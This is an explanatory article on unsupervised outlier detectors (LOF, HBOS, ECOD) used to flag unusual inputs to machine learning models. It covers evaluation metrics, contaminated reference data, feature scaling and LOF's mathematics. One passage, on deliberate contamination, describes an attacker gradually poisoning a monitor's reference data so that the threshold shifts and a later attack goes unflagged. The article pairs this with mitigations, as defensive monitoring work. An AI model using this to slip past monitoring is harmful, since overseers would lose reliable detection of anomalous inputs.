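# Unsupervised outlier detection (LOF, HBOS, ECOD) for flagging unusual inputs to machine learning systems

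## What unsupervised outlier detectors do

An unsupervised outlier detector learns what most records in an unlabelled collection look like and scores any record by how far it departs from the rest. Banks use these detectors to find fraud, and network operators use them to find intrusions. A newer use is to check each input to a machine learning model before anyone relies on the model's answer.

A chest X-ray classifier shows why the check is worth having. Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022), in *A knee cannot have lung disease*, trained CheXnet, a well-known neural network for finding lung disease, and then gave it X-rays of hands, arms and various other body parts, 3,860 images from each of three public collections. A hospital can make the same mistake by accident, for instance when staff X-ray several parts of one patient and mix up the labels. The network had 15 outputs, 14 for findings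 and one for "no finding", and none of them meant "not a chest". It classed every one of the foreign images as lung disease. The researchers then computed a separate number for each image: the distance between the network's internal representation of it and the average representations of the classes in the training data. That distance told chest images from the others almost perfectly, scoring between 97.3% and 98.8% on a scale where 50% is chance. (It made use of the training labels, so it was not strictly unsupervised, but the division of labour is the same: one program answers and another measures how strange the question was.)

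Rejecting the classifier's low-confidence answers would be simpler, but it works less well. Two scores that Wollek and colleagues took from CheXnet's own outputs reached only 67% to 79% on the same scale. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It shows that, for networks whose units compute max(0, t), a large share of those in use, moving far enough from the training data in almost any direction raises the confidence. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. If almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually stays inside a single region, where the class scores grow at different rates and the confidence in the leading class tends to 1. The theorem does not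 directly cover images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values cannot.

Larger models still have this problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images that had not been supplied. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since succeeded by newer versions. On average, they described visual details of the missing images, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. A one-line check that the file arrived would catch this failure, but a detector is meant for inputs that do arrive and are unusual in ways nobody listed beforehand.

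### Outliers, scores and flags

The usual definition of an outlier, from the statistician Douglas Hawkins (1980), is an observation "which deviates so much from other observations as to arouse suspicions" that a different mechanism produced it. An older definition by Frank Grubbs (1969), quoted in Goldstein and Uchida's *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data* (2016), requires only that the observation appear to deviate markedly from the rest of the sample. Hawkins's definition adds the reason people care about outliers, which is that they may come from a different mechanism, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest clinic, a broken sensor or a thief using a credit card. A detector can measure only the deviation, so somebody has to investigate to find out whether a different mechanism was responsible. Most of this literature uses "anomaly"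 and "outlier" to mean the same thing.

Machine learning researchers more often speak of an out-of-distribution input, which comes from a different source than the model's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that safety authorities, including the European aviation regulator EASA, have stressed the need to monitor for such inputs. Some out-of-distribution inputs are also outliers, but others look so ordinary that no outlier score will flag them, while a rare but legitimate input from the same source as the training data can look very unusual.

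Most work before 2000 classified each data point as either an outlier or not. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) argued in *LOF* for measuring the degree instead, and nearly all detectors now return an outlier score, a number that is higher the more unusual the input looks. The score is not a probability, and scores from different detectors are not comparable. To turn scores into flags, somebody chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input whose score exceeds it.

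In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, a study led from the US Food and Drug Administration, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) score images and flag them in two separate steps. They turn each expected image into a vector of features (measured attributes) and average these vectors. A new image's score is its distance from, or similarity to, that average. The system flags the image if its score is more than three standard deviations from the mean score of the expected images. It caught 98.0% of CT slices in the wrong plane and 98.4% of X-rays that did not show a chest, but 85.4% of children's chest X-rays in a stream meant for adults. The lower rate for children is not surprising, since a child's chest looks more like an adult's than another body part, such as a hand, does.

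Teams can have good reasons to choose different thresholds. The monitor in *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) stops unfamiliar recordings from going through automatically, and it sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances within the training data. This threshold is deliberately strict because in forensic work an unreliable verdict does more harm than an extra review. An input is unusual only relative to particular reference data. The monitor also raised alerts on some recordings from the same benchmark as the training data, because recordings from that benchmark can still differ from those in the reference set.

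### What the detector has to learn from

Goldstein and Uchida distinguish three set-ups by what anyone knows about the data.

Supervised anomaly detection trains an ordinary classifier on labelled examples to tell anomalies from normal records. This has limited practical use because people seldom have the labels, and the classifier may miss any kind of anomaly that nobody has labelled yet.

A model trained only on clean normal data learns to describe normal records, and any record that departs from that description counts as anomalous. Goldstein and Uchida call this semi-supervised, but *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a large comparison of detectors, mostly uses the term for data in which only a few anomalies are labeled.

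In the strictly unsupervised setting, the data are unlabelled and include an unknown share of anomalies. Detection then depends on the assumptions that anomalies are rare and that their features differ from those of normal records.

Input monitoring usually resembles the clean-data set-up. The operator treats the model's training data, or a stretch of past inputs, as normal and compares later inputs with it. But operators rarely inspect every record in this reference data, so it probably contains a few corrupt or foreign ones. Han and colleagues point out that anomaly detection usually does not assume an anomaly-free training set, whereas related fields such as out-of-distribution detection may. Unsupervised methods are therefore a natural choice for a monitor whose reference data may contain anomalies.

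In the textbook unsupervised task, the detector ranks the rows of one fixed table against each other, with no split between training and test data, as when an auditor checks last year's invoices. A monitor instead has to fit a model to reference data once and then score new inputs as they arrive, often before the main model returns its answer. Han and colleagues call this the inductive setting and run their whole benchmark in it.

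Scoring an input against the other rows in a fixed table can give a different result from scoring it against a separate reference collection. Suppose an attacker sends 200 near-identical strange requests. If all 200 are in the table, they are close neighbours of one another, and a detector that looks for isolated points may miss them. If the detector instead scores each request against data collected before the attack, the 200th looks as strange as the first, as long as nobody adds the requests to the reference data.

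### Four kinds of anomaly

Detectors differ in which oddities they can find, and Han and colleagues sort the oddities into four kinds.

| Kind | What makes it unusual | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | It lies far from all ordinary data | A patient record with a body temperature of 60 °C |
| Local | It stands out only against its own neighbourhood | A flat that costs a third more than the identical flats around it, at a price common elsewhere in the city |
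| Dependency | Each value is ordinary, but the combination breaks the usual relation between features | A day of 26 °C in January, in a town where summers are warm |
| Clustered | It belongs to a group of outliers that resemble one another | Fifty fake accounts from one script, all with the same birthday |

The January example adapts one from Goldstein and Uchida, who class it as a "contextual" anomaly. In a list of temperatures between 0 and 35 °C, a reading of 26 °C is unremarkable, so a detector has no basis for flagging it. Adding the month as a second feature gives a detector the information it needs to flag 26 °C in January as unusual.

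Han and colleagues test detectors on one kind of anomaly at a time by fitting a statistical model to the normal records of a real data set, then altering the model to generate anomalies. For local anomalies, they multiply the model's covariance by 5, which spreads the points about 2.2 times as widely around the same centres. For clustered anomalies, they multiply the mean by 5, which moves the whole group away together. They draw global anomalies evenly from the range between 1.1 times each feature's minimum and 1.1 times its maximum. Dependency anomalies keep each feature's distribution but lose all relation between the features. Real anomalies are messier and can belong to more than one kind, and public data sets tend to mix the kinds.

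### How to tell whether a detector works

Four figures recur in the literature. To compute them one needs test inputs whose true status somebody knows. Take eight inputs, two of them outliers, in order of score:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 9.1 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Truth | outlier | inlier | inlier | outlier | inlier | inlier | inlier | inlier |

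The detection rate is the share of true outliers that the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs (inliers) that it flags. Both depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 5.5, the system flags the top three inputs, for a detection rate of 1/2 and a false-alarm rate of 2/6 (33%). Lowering the threshold to 5.0 catches the second outlier without adding false alarms. Raising it to 7 removes both false alarms and still catches one outlier.

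AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier scores above a randomly chosen inlier, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This example has 2 × 6 = 12 pairs of an outlier and an inlier. The outlier at rank 1 scores above all six inliers and the one at rank 4 scores above four of them, so AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A tied pair would count as half. The distance score in the X-ray study reached AUROCs of 97% and more.

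Average precision measures how pure the top of the list is. Go down the ranking, stop at each outlier, and note what share of the inputs so far are outliers. At rank 1 the share is 1/1 and at rank 4 it is 2/4, and the average of the two is 0.75. In a large collection, random scores give an average precision close to the share of outliers, whatever that share is. (In a list as short as this one luck does much better: random orderings average 0.43, not 0.25.)

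AUROC and average precision diverge when outliers are rare, as they normally are in monitoring. If each inlier in the table were replaced with a thousand inliers of about the same score, AUROC would not change, because outliers would still rank above inliers in the same proportion of pairs. But the second outlier would fall to rank 2,002, average precision would drop to 0.50, and an operator would have to review 2,000 false alarms to catch both outliers. A high AUROC alone is therefore a poor guide to an operator's daily workload. For this reason, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision summarises, when unfamiliar inputs are scarce.

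### Families of detectors

Neighbour-based detectors measure how far a point lies from its nearest reference points or, in the case of LOF (local outlier factor), how sparse its surroundings are compared with those of its neighbours. Per-feature detectors score each feature separately and combine the results; HBOS uses histograms and ECOD uses tail probabilities. Tree-based detectors repeatedly split the data at random and treat a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to isolate it. Boundary-based detectors, such as the one-class support vector machine, fit a surface around most of the data and score a point by its position relative to that surface. Reconstruction-based detectors compress an input, rebuild it, and use the error as the score, because a model fitted to ordinary data should rebuild unusual data badly. Pretrained detectors are neural networks already trained on many other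 data sets, so they can score a new one with little or no further training.

### Ten points to try them on

A data set of ten points with two features shows how differently these families can behave. Nine of the points lie on a diagonal line, at (1, 1), (2, 2) and so on up to (9, 9). The tenth is q = (3.5, 6.5).

For example, a data set might describe ten boxes in a shoe shop, with the left shoe's size as the first feature and the right shoe's size as the second. Nine boxes hold matching pairs, but box q holds a size 3.5 left shoe and a size 6.5 right shoe.

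Anyone who opens the ten boxes will pick q as the unusual one, because its left shoe is size 3.5 and its right shoe is size 6.5. This is a small example of a dependency anomaly: each size is ordinary for its side in this shop, but the combination is not. A clerk with separate lists of left and right shoes would be more likely to query the 1s and the 9s.

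## Preparing the reference data and features

The choice of reference data comes before the choice of algorithm, because whether an input is unusual depends on the data it is compared with. Box q stands out in the shoe shop only because the other nine boxes hold matching pairs. In a shop for people whose feet differ in size, it might be ordinary.

### Choosing the reference set

An operator can usually choose the model's training data, recent inputs, or a smaller sample that people have checked as the reference. Suppose a hospital trained its chest X-ray model on adults and opened a children's ward two months ago. A detector that uses the training data as its reference will tend to flag the children's X-rays, which is useful because the model never learned from any. A detector that uses last month's inputs will flag few of them because they were common by then, although the model is no better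 prepared for them. Recent inputs are a better reference for detecting a change from this week, such as a new scanner fault.

The training data is the default reference set for guarding a model, but it becomes outdated. If a hospital buys a new scanner, every image may differ slightly from the training data and trigger frequent alarms, whether or not the model still works well. Training sets can also contain far more rare cases than occur in use, because teams add them on purpose, and a detector will then treat those cases as common.

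A hand-checked reference sample is usually small, which can limit how many outliers it helps catch. In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) trained one detector and varied only the set of past scores with which they compared each new score. On the shuttle benchmark, a clean set drawn from 50 randomly chosen, hand-labelled points caught fewer outliers than a large, uncleaned set. With 40 reference points, an input that scores above all of them ranks first out of 41, which puts it in the top 2.4%, so a rule that flags only the top 2% can never flag anything.

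### Masking and swamping

Masking occurs when outliers in the reference data hide other outliers. *Outliagnostics* (2019) defines it as a case where a second outlier emerges only after removing the first. Conversely, swamping occurs when an ordinary point looks like an outlier only because a real outlier has distorted the fit.

An outlier in the reference data can make a detection rule miss other outliers or flag ordinary values. For example, in a set of six temperature readings of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and a faulty 100, the fault moves the mean from 10 to 25 and the standard deviation from 1.4 to 33.6. A rule that flags anything more than three standard deviations from the mean will now miss a new reading of 60, which is only about one standard deviation away. Without the fault, it would be about 35 standard deviations away. A rule that flags anything more than 10 degrees from the mean will now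 flag all five ordinary readings, because they are 13 to 17 degrees from the new mean.

Nearest-neighbour distance doesn't depend on a mean, but duplicates in the reference data can hide an outlier from it. In the ten-point data set, q is 2.12 from its nearest neighbour, (5, 5), while every point on the diagonal has a neighbour 1.41 away, so q gets the highest score. Adding a second copy of q puts its nearest neighbour at distance 0, the lowest possible score. If the score is instead the distance to the fifth-nearest reference point, five added copies have the same effect. Han and colleagues' corruption tests, which copy anomalies several times, show the same weakness in most unsupervised detectors.

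Bershtman and Cohen (2026), in *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, measured how much anomalies in the reference data worsen detection on 47 public data sets. They ran each detector once with anomaly-free reference data and once with reference data that kept each data set's natural share of anomalies. The table gives the mean AUROC.

| Detector | Clean reference data | Contaminated reference data |
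|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.851 | 0.739 |
| LOF | 0.829 | 0.654 |
| HBOS | 0.774 | 0.744 |
| ECOD | 0.742 | 0.739 |

The neighbour-based detectors outperform the others only when the reference data is clean. The size of each drop is approximate because the test sets differ between the columns. ECOD's very small drop may also be misleading, because the software computes some of its statistics from the batch it is scoring, so those statistics included anomalies even in the "clean" runs.

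The worst case was the http data set, where the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour distance fell from 0.999 to 0.016, meaning that almost every anomaly scored as more ordinary than almost every normal record. Judging by the data set's anomaly rate, the reference data contained only about 27 anomalies among 7,000 records. Bershtman and Cohen do not analyse http separately, but they explain that, in general, an anomaly in the reference data makes similar test anomalies look normal. If the 27 anomalies closely resembled one another, they would be enough to cause this. HBOS still scored 0.995 on the same data, probably because 27 records out of 7,000 still make a very short bar in a histogram.

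Contamination also harms models that fit a shape to the whole data set. *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data* (2026) reports that it cut the AUROC of a Gaussian mixture, which describes data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, from 0.879 to 0.659. The paper suggests that the outliers pull the fit towards themselves. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) found in simulations that masking was worse when the outliers were densely clustered.

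Contamination can also be deliberate, since anyone who can add to the reference data can shift what counts as normal. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, describes an attacker who submits data within the accepted range that gradually moves the threshold, until the real attack goes undetected. Monitors that refit on recent inputs are the most exposed. Keeping a fixed reference set alongside the updated one limits the risk, as does reviewing inputs before adding them to the reference data.

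Some methods try to clean the data automatically. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its inputs, and removes points according to how their reconstructions behave early in training. The operator does not need to know the share of anomalies beforehand. Bershtman and Cohen keep every reference point but, in their own detector, inflate the distance to any that lies far from its neighbours, so that an input beside such a point no longer looks ordinary. This raised their mean AUROC by 0.028. AUROC rose by more than 0.01 on 27 data sets but fell by more than 0.01 on 10. On one of those 10, the anomalies in the reference data did not look isolated, so the method treated them as normal.

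Cleaning helps mainly when contamination is heavy. The same weighting added 0.001 when injected anomalies made up 2% of the reference data and 0.020 when they made up 20%. *Image Outlier Detection Without Training using RANSAC* (2023) found that filtering the reference images first helped almost every detector when contamination was severe.

### Putting features on a common scale

If one person is 30 and earns $50,000 and another is 80 and earns $50,100, the distance between them, with age in years and income in dollars, is √(50² + 100²), or about 112. The 100-dollar income gap contributes 10,000 to the sum under the root, four times as much as the 2,500 from the 50-year age gap. If income were in thousands of dollars, its contribution would shrink to 0.01 and the distance would depend almost entirely on age.

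Without scaling, a distance-based detector can miss anomalies in features with small ranges (*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, 2020). Min-max scaling maps each feature's smallest value to 0 and its largest to 1. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Outliers distort both. If most incomes lie between $20,000 and $200,000 but one is $10 million, min-max scaling puts the ordinary incomes in the bottom 2% of the range, so income barely affects the distance between most inputs. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) describes this side effect. The remedy in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* is to subtract the median and divide by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, because a few extreme values barely change either one.

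The values used to rescale the features should come from the reference data alone. If a monitor rescaled each new batch by the batch's own minimum and maximum, a batch containing only strange inputs could look normal.

Some detectors are more sensitive to feature scale than others. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars can change LOF's scores, because income then weighs less against the other features. It does not affect a histogram with equal-width bins, because the bin edges shrink along with the data.

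Taking logarithms of a feature affects both LOF and HBOS. Suppose the reference data has six incomes, each double the last, from $10,000 to $320,000. In dollars, the gap between the top two is 16 times the gap between the bottom two, but on a logarithmic scale all the gaps are equal and the top earner is no longer isolated. A histogram with two equal-width bins puts five incomes in one bin and one in the other when they are in dollars, but three in each after taking logarithms. The ECDF (the share of reference values at or below a given value) stays the same because it depends only on the order of the incomes, and $320,000 is the largest either way. ECOD scores can still change, because ECOD also uses each feature's skewness, which a logarithm can alter.

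Min-max scaling removes the effect of a change of units, but not of a nonlinear transformation such as a logarithm. Agrahari Baniya, Aryal and KC (2021) tested the effect of such transformations in *A Novel Data Pre-processing Technique* by replacing the features of eight data sets with their logarithms, squares, square roots and inverses. Taking logarithms lowered LOF's AUROC from 0.619 to 0.422 on one medical data set, Pima, and raised it from 0.615 to 0.698 on another, Annthyroid. Replacing every value with its rank removes the dependence on scale, but it also discards the distances between values. On a third data set, Lymph, using ranks lowered LOF's AUROC from 0.999 to 0.776.

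The evidence on normalising features for LOF is mixed as well. In *Unsupervised Feature Construction for Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (2025), normalising helped LOF on most of the data and hurt it on one collection, while isolation forest, a tree-based detector, did well without it. Taking logarithms can hurt isolation forest, though. In Agrahari Baniya and colleagues' tests, it lowered the detector's AUROC on Pima from 0.665 to 0.463. Nobody can see such losses without labels, so the choice has to depend on what the feature measures. Logarithms suit quantities that people compare by ratio, such as incomes or file sizes.

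### Categories and missing values

Numbering the categories of a feature, say card = 1, cash = 2 and transfer = 3, puts transfer twice as far from card as cash is, although these distances have no meaning. The usual alternative is a separate 0/1 feature for each category, but these features can dominate the distance between records. As Goldstein and Uchida point out, two records differ by either 0 or 1 on such a feature, while two values of a numeric feature such as length, scaled to the same range, usually differ by much less. They suggest giving features different ranges or weighting the distance.

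Standardising a 0/1 category feature can make every member of a rare but legitimate category look more like an outlier. If 1% of reference records belong to the category, the feature has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so standardising puts members and non-members about 10 units apart. A histogram suits categories better because it can give each one its own bar, whereas an ECDF requires an order that categories do not have.

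Benchmarks often delete rows with missing values. The breast-cancer data set *WBC (version#02)*, prepared at LMU Munich, omits 16 such rows, two of them outliers. A monitor, however, cannot delete a newly submitted input. Replacing a missing value with the median can make the input look more ordinary than it is, and a placeholder such as −999 makes it look extreme. A workable compromise is to fill in the median and add a 0/1 feature that marks the value as missing, because an unexpected gap may itself indicate a fault.

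### Irrelevant features and many dimensions

Every feature included in a distance adds some variation to it, whether or not the feature helps reveal anomalies. In tests by Han and colleagues, unsupervised detectors performed worse when noise features were added to the data.

Suppose a data set has d independent features, each following a standard normal distribution. The difference between two random points on one feature has variance 2, so the squared difference has mean 2 and variance 8. Over d features, the squared distance has mean 2d and standard deviation √(8d). The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(2/d), which is 1 at d = 2 and 0.1 at d = 200. With 200 features, distances average about 20, with a standard deviation of about 1. The nearest neighbour is not much nearer than any other point, and small amounts of noise can change which point it is.

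If an input is ordinary except for one feature that is five standard deviations from the mean, that feature's expected contribution to a squared distance rises from 2 to 26. With two features, the expected total rises from 4 to 28, which is easy to detect. With 200 features, it rises from 400 to 424, an increase well within the normal spread of 40.

More features help if the anomaly shows in all of them. A shift of one standard deviation in each of d features adds d to the expected squared distance, which is half the normal spread at d = 2 and five times the spread at d = 200. The number of features is still a poor guide to how hard detection will be. In Bershtman and Cohen's tests, no detector reached an AUROC of 0.55 on the speech data set, which has 400 nearly normal features. On musk, which has 166 features, the plain nearest-neighbour distance reached an AUROC of 1.0 with clean reference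 data.

An operator without labels can still drop features that should be irrelevant, such as record numbers. Duplicated features also matter, because a distance computed from the same measurement in both centimetres and inches counts it twice, even after scaling.

### Checking the reference set

The simplest check is to score the reference data itself and read the records with the highest outlier scores. Among the 5% of reference points that Bershtman and Cohen's method ranked as least trustworthy, 31% were anomalies, compared with 12% of the reference data as a whole. Reading the top-ranked records therefore finds anomalies faster than reading at random, but deleting them all would mostly remove good records.

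Bashari and colleagues measured the effect of such deletion on image data, with a target false-alarm rate of 1% and 3% of the reference set contaminated. Deleting as many top-scored points as there were outliers raised the false-alarm rate to 2.7%. When they labelled the 50 highest-scoring points and removed only the confirmed outliers, the rate stayed at 1.0% and the system caught about 50% more outliers than with the uncleaned set.

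Clustered anomalies may not reach the top of the list, so duplicates and tight groups from one source or one hour are worth searching for separately. Duplicates justify a closer look but do not prove there is a problem. Of the 234 that LMU counted in the breast-cancer data, 231 were inliers. If a group looks suspicious, the operator can remove it, refit the detector and check whether other records rise in the ranking, which would mean the group had been masking them.

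Another check is to hold back the most recent week of reference data and score it against the rest. If many ordinary records score high, the reference set does not cover normal use. The operator can also submit a few inputs that should be flagged. If a knee X-ray gets a low score, the reference data may well contain knee X-rays.

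## Comparing local densities with LOF

LOF compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It takes its notion of density from density-based clustering, which finds groups by looking for crowded regions. A simpler score shows why the comparison is needed. This score is the distance from a point to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a whole number that the user picks.

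### The distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

In 1998 Edwin Knorr and Raymond Ng defined an outlier as a point with too few other points within a fixed distance. Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000), objected that users would have trouble choosing that distance and that a yes-or-no answer gives no ranking. They scored each point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and reported the n points with the highest scores, so the user chooses k and n instead of a distance.

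The ranking can depend heavily on k. In the ten-point data set, q has the highest score at k = 1 but only the third highest at k = 2. Its second-nearest neighbours, (4, 4) and (6, 6), are 2.55 away. The two ends of the line, (1, 1) and (9, 9), have all their neighbours on one side, so their second neighbour is 2.83 away. A variant in *Fast Outlier Detection in High Dimensional Spaces* scores each point by the sum of its distances to all k neighbours. At k = 2 the sum is 4.67 for q and 4.24 for each end of the line, which puts q first again.

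### Clusters of different density

Both scores measure distance on one scale for the whole data set, which works poorly when some ordinary points are much more spread out than others. Breunig and colleagues illustrate this with a figure showing a sparse cluster of 400 points, a dense cluster of 100 and two outliers. One outlier, o₁, lies well away from both clusters, so any distance-based method will detect it. The other, o₂, lies just outside the dense cluster.

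Suppose neighbouring points are 10 apart in the sparse cluster and 1 apart in the dense one, and o₂ is 5 away from the dense cluster. The nearest-neighbour distance is then 5 for o₂ and 10 for each of the 400 ordinary points in the sparse cluster, so a threshold low enough to flag o₂ also flags all 400. Raising k does not help. Because o₂ has a hundred tightly packed points just beyond its nearest neighbour, its score grows more slowly than the scores of points in the sparse cluster. Breunig and colleagues prove that under Knorr and Ng's definition, too, no setting flags o₂ without also flagging points in the sparse cluster if every point in that cluster is farther from its nearest neighbour than o₂ is from the dense cluster.

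Payment data can have this structure. An extra 60 euros is unusual at a ticket machine where nearly everyone pays between 2 and 5 euros, but would be unremarkable at a jeweller's.

A distance-based detector can be run with several settings, flagging only the points that all of them flag. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2005), in *Capabilities of outlier detection schemes in large datasets, framework and methodologies*, show that this can work for an outlier beside one dense cluster with a larger sparse cluster far away. They also construct a data set with two dense clusters, a sparse cluster and two outliers, and show that no combination of settings works on it. LOF separates both outliers with a single threshold and k = 1. They chose the data set's proportions so that the proof would hold, so it shows that such cases exist, not that they are common.

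### From distances to LOF

LOF takes five steps. Below, d(p, o) is the distance between points p and o.

The k-distance of p is the distance from p to its k-th nearest other point. It sets the radius of p's neighborhood, and it is short in dense regions and long in sparse ones.

The neighbourhood of p contains every other point within the k-distance of p. It can have more than k members when several points are equally far from p. For example, if one point lies at distance 1 from p, two at distance 2 and three at distance 3, the 4-distance is 3 and the neighbourhood has six members.

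The reachability distance of p from a neighbour o is

reach(p, o) = max{k-distance(o), d(p, o)}.

The reachability distance of p from o is the actual distance between them or o's k-distance, whichever is larger. All points within o's k-distance therefore count as equally far from o, which keeps accidental differences in spacing from looking like differences in density. A larger k increases this smoothing. Swapping p and o can change the result, because the formula uses only o's k-distance.

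The local reachability density converts these distances into a density:

lrd(p) = 1 / (the average of reach(p, o) over all neighbours o of p).

If the reachability distances from p to its neighbours average 2, the density is 0.5.

The local outlier factor compares this density with those of the neighbours:

LOF(p) = (the average of lrd(o) over all neighbours o of p) / lrd(p).

A point as dense as its neighbours scores 1, and a point half as dense scores 2. In the example with spacings of 10 and 1, LOF at k = 1 is about 5 for o₂ and about 1 for the points in the sparse cluster, so a threshold between these scores flags only o₂.

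*OPTICS-OF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 1999), a forerunner of LOF, gave similar results on a smaller data set with two clusters of 20 points and three outliers. The two outliers that a distance-based method could also find scored 3.6 and 2.0, and the one beside the dense cluster scored 1.4. All 40 cluster points scored between 0.993 and 1.003.

### LOF on the ten points

With k = 2, q has three neighbours because two points tie for second place. The nearest is (5, 5), at distance 2.12, followed by (4, 4) and (6, 6), both at 2.55. All three have a 2-distance of 1.41, which is less than their distance to q, so the reachability distances are 2.12, 2.55 and 2.55. Their average is 2.407, and q's density is 1/2.407, or about 0.415.

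Each of q's three neighbours has two neighbours of its own on the line, one on either side, at a reachability distance of 1.414. Each of the three therefore has a density of 1/1.414, or 0.707. The LOF of q is 0.707/0.415, or about 1.70.

| Point | 2-distance | Density (lrd) | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 2.55 | 0.415 | 1.70 |
| (1, 1) and (9, 9) | 2.83 | 0.471 | 1.25 |
| (2, 2) and (8, 8) | 1.41 | 0.471 | 1.25 |
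| (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6) | 1.41 | 0.707 | 1.00 |
| (3, 3) and (7, 7) | 1.41 | 0.707 | 0.83 |

LOF ranks q first because q is much sparser than all three of its neighbours, while the ends of the line are not much sparser than the points next to them. The plain 2-distance ranked q behind both ends.

The smoothing step also makes the gap between the scores of q and the ends much wider. The point (2, 2) is 1.41 from (1, 1), but (1, 1) has a 2-distance of 2.83, so the reachability distance is 2.83. This lowers the density of (2, 2) to that of (1, 1), and the two get the same score. With plain distances, the ends would score 1.50 and q would still score 1.70.

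Software may treat ties differently. If a program keeps exactly two neighbours for q, dropping either (4, 4) or (6, 6), the LOF of q is 1.65.

### How high a score can go

Breunig and colleagues prove that a point has a LOF close to 1 if it is deep inside a cluster, meaning that its neighbours and their neighbours all belong to the cluster. If the largest reachability distance between any two points of the cluster is (1 + ε) times the smallest, then a deep point's LOF lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. For ε = 0.1, the LOF lies between 0.91 and 1.10.

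This result can give loose bounds, because the largest reachability distance can be the distance between opposite ends of the cluster. If the nine points on the diagonal count as one cluster, the largest reachability distance is 11.3 and the smallest is 1.41, a ratio of 8. The result then guarantees only that the LOF of (5, 5) is between 0.125 and 8.

Their Theorem 1 applies to any point and uses only the distances near it. It needs two sets of reachability distances: the direct ones, from p to its neighbours, and the indirect ones, from those neighbours to their own neighbours. The theorem is

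(smallest direct) / (largest indirect) ≤ LOF(p) ≤ (largest direct) / (smallest indirect).

The proof starts from the density of p, which is 1 divided by an average of direct distances. This average is at least the smallest direct distance, so the density is at most 1/(smallest direct distance). Similarly, each neighbour's density is at least 1/(largest indirect distance). Dividing the neighbours' average density by the density of p gives the lower bound. Swapping "smallest" and "largest" in this argument gives the upper bound.

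In the paper's example, k is 3 and a point lies some way outside a cluster. The smallest direct distance is 4 times the largest indirect one, and the largest direct distance is 6 times the smallest indirect one, so the point's LOF is between 4 and 6. For q, the direct distances run from 2.12 to 2.55 and every indirect distance is 1.41, so its LOF is between 1.50 and 1.80. For (5, 5), all the distances equal 1.41, so by the theorem its LOF is exactly 1.

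The bounds are tight when a point's neighbours all come from one evenly spaced cluster. If the direct and indirect distances each vary by 10% around their averages, and the direct average is 5 times the indirect one, the bounds are 4.1 and 6.1. LOF depends only on the ratios between distances, so multiplying every distance in the data set by the same number doesn't change it.

The bounds in Theorem 1 can be far apart when the neighbours come from clusters of different density. Suppose a point is 10 away from all six of its neighbours. Three belong to a dense cluster with reachability distances of 1, and three to a sparse cluster with reachability distances of 5. Theorem 1 then bounds the LOF between 10/5 = 2 and 10/1 = 10. A second theorem in the paper treats each group separately and weights it by its share of the neighbours, which gives an LOF of exactly 10 × (0.5/1 + 0.5/5) = 6. The dense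 cluster contributes 5 of that 6, so a few neighbours from a very dense group can largely determine a point's score.

### Choosing k

LOF can go up or down as k grows, even when all the points come from a single bell-shaped cluster. In the ten-point data set, increasing k from 2 to 3 lowers q's LOF from 1.70 to 0.96 and its rank from first to eighth. The points (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6) each have only two close neighbours, and their third-nearest neighbour is q. Their densities fall to about 0.4, slightly below q's, so q no longer looks sparse beside them.

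Breunig and colleagues recommend using LOF with a k of at least 10, so ten points are too few to follow their advice. In their simulations with a bell-shaped cluster, the spread of the scores stabilized only once k reached about 10. In evenly scattered data, where no point should stand out, smaller values of k gave some points scores well above 1.

They also advise using a range of k instead of one value. The lower end is the size of the smallest group that should count as a cluster, so that a nearby point could be an outlier relative to it. If a group has fewer than k members, its members and a nearby outlier are in each other's neighbourhoods and get similar scores. A lower end of 10 to 20 worked for most of the data sets they tried. The upper end is the size of the largest group of close-together points that could still be outliers.

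They demonstrate this with three groups of 10, 35 and 500 points.

- The 500 points score close to 1 at every k from 10 to 50.
- The 10 points are strong outliers for k between 10 and 35.
- The 35 points look ordinary until k = 36, when their neighbourhoods begin to include some of the 10. From then on the two groups behave much like a single group of 45. At k = 45 that combined group begins to have neighbours among the 500, and its members start to score as outliers.

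Whether 35 similar records are a small cluster or 35 outliers depends on the application. An operator who worries that 35 near-identical fraudulent records may have entered the reference data should choose an upper end well above 35, while one who expects legitimate groups of that size should stay below 35.

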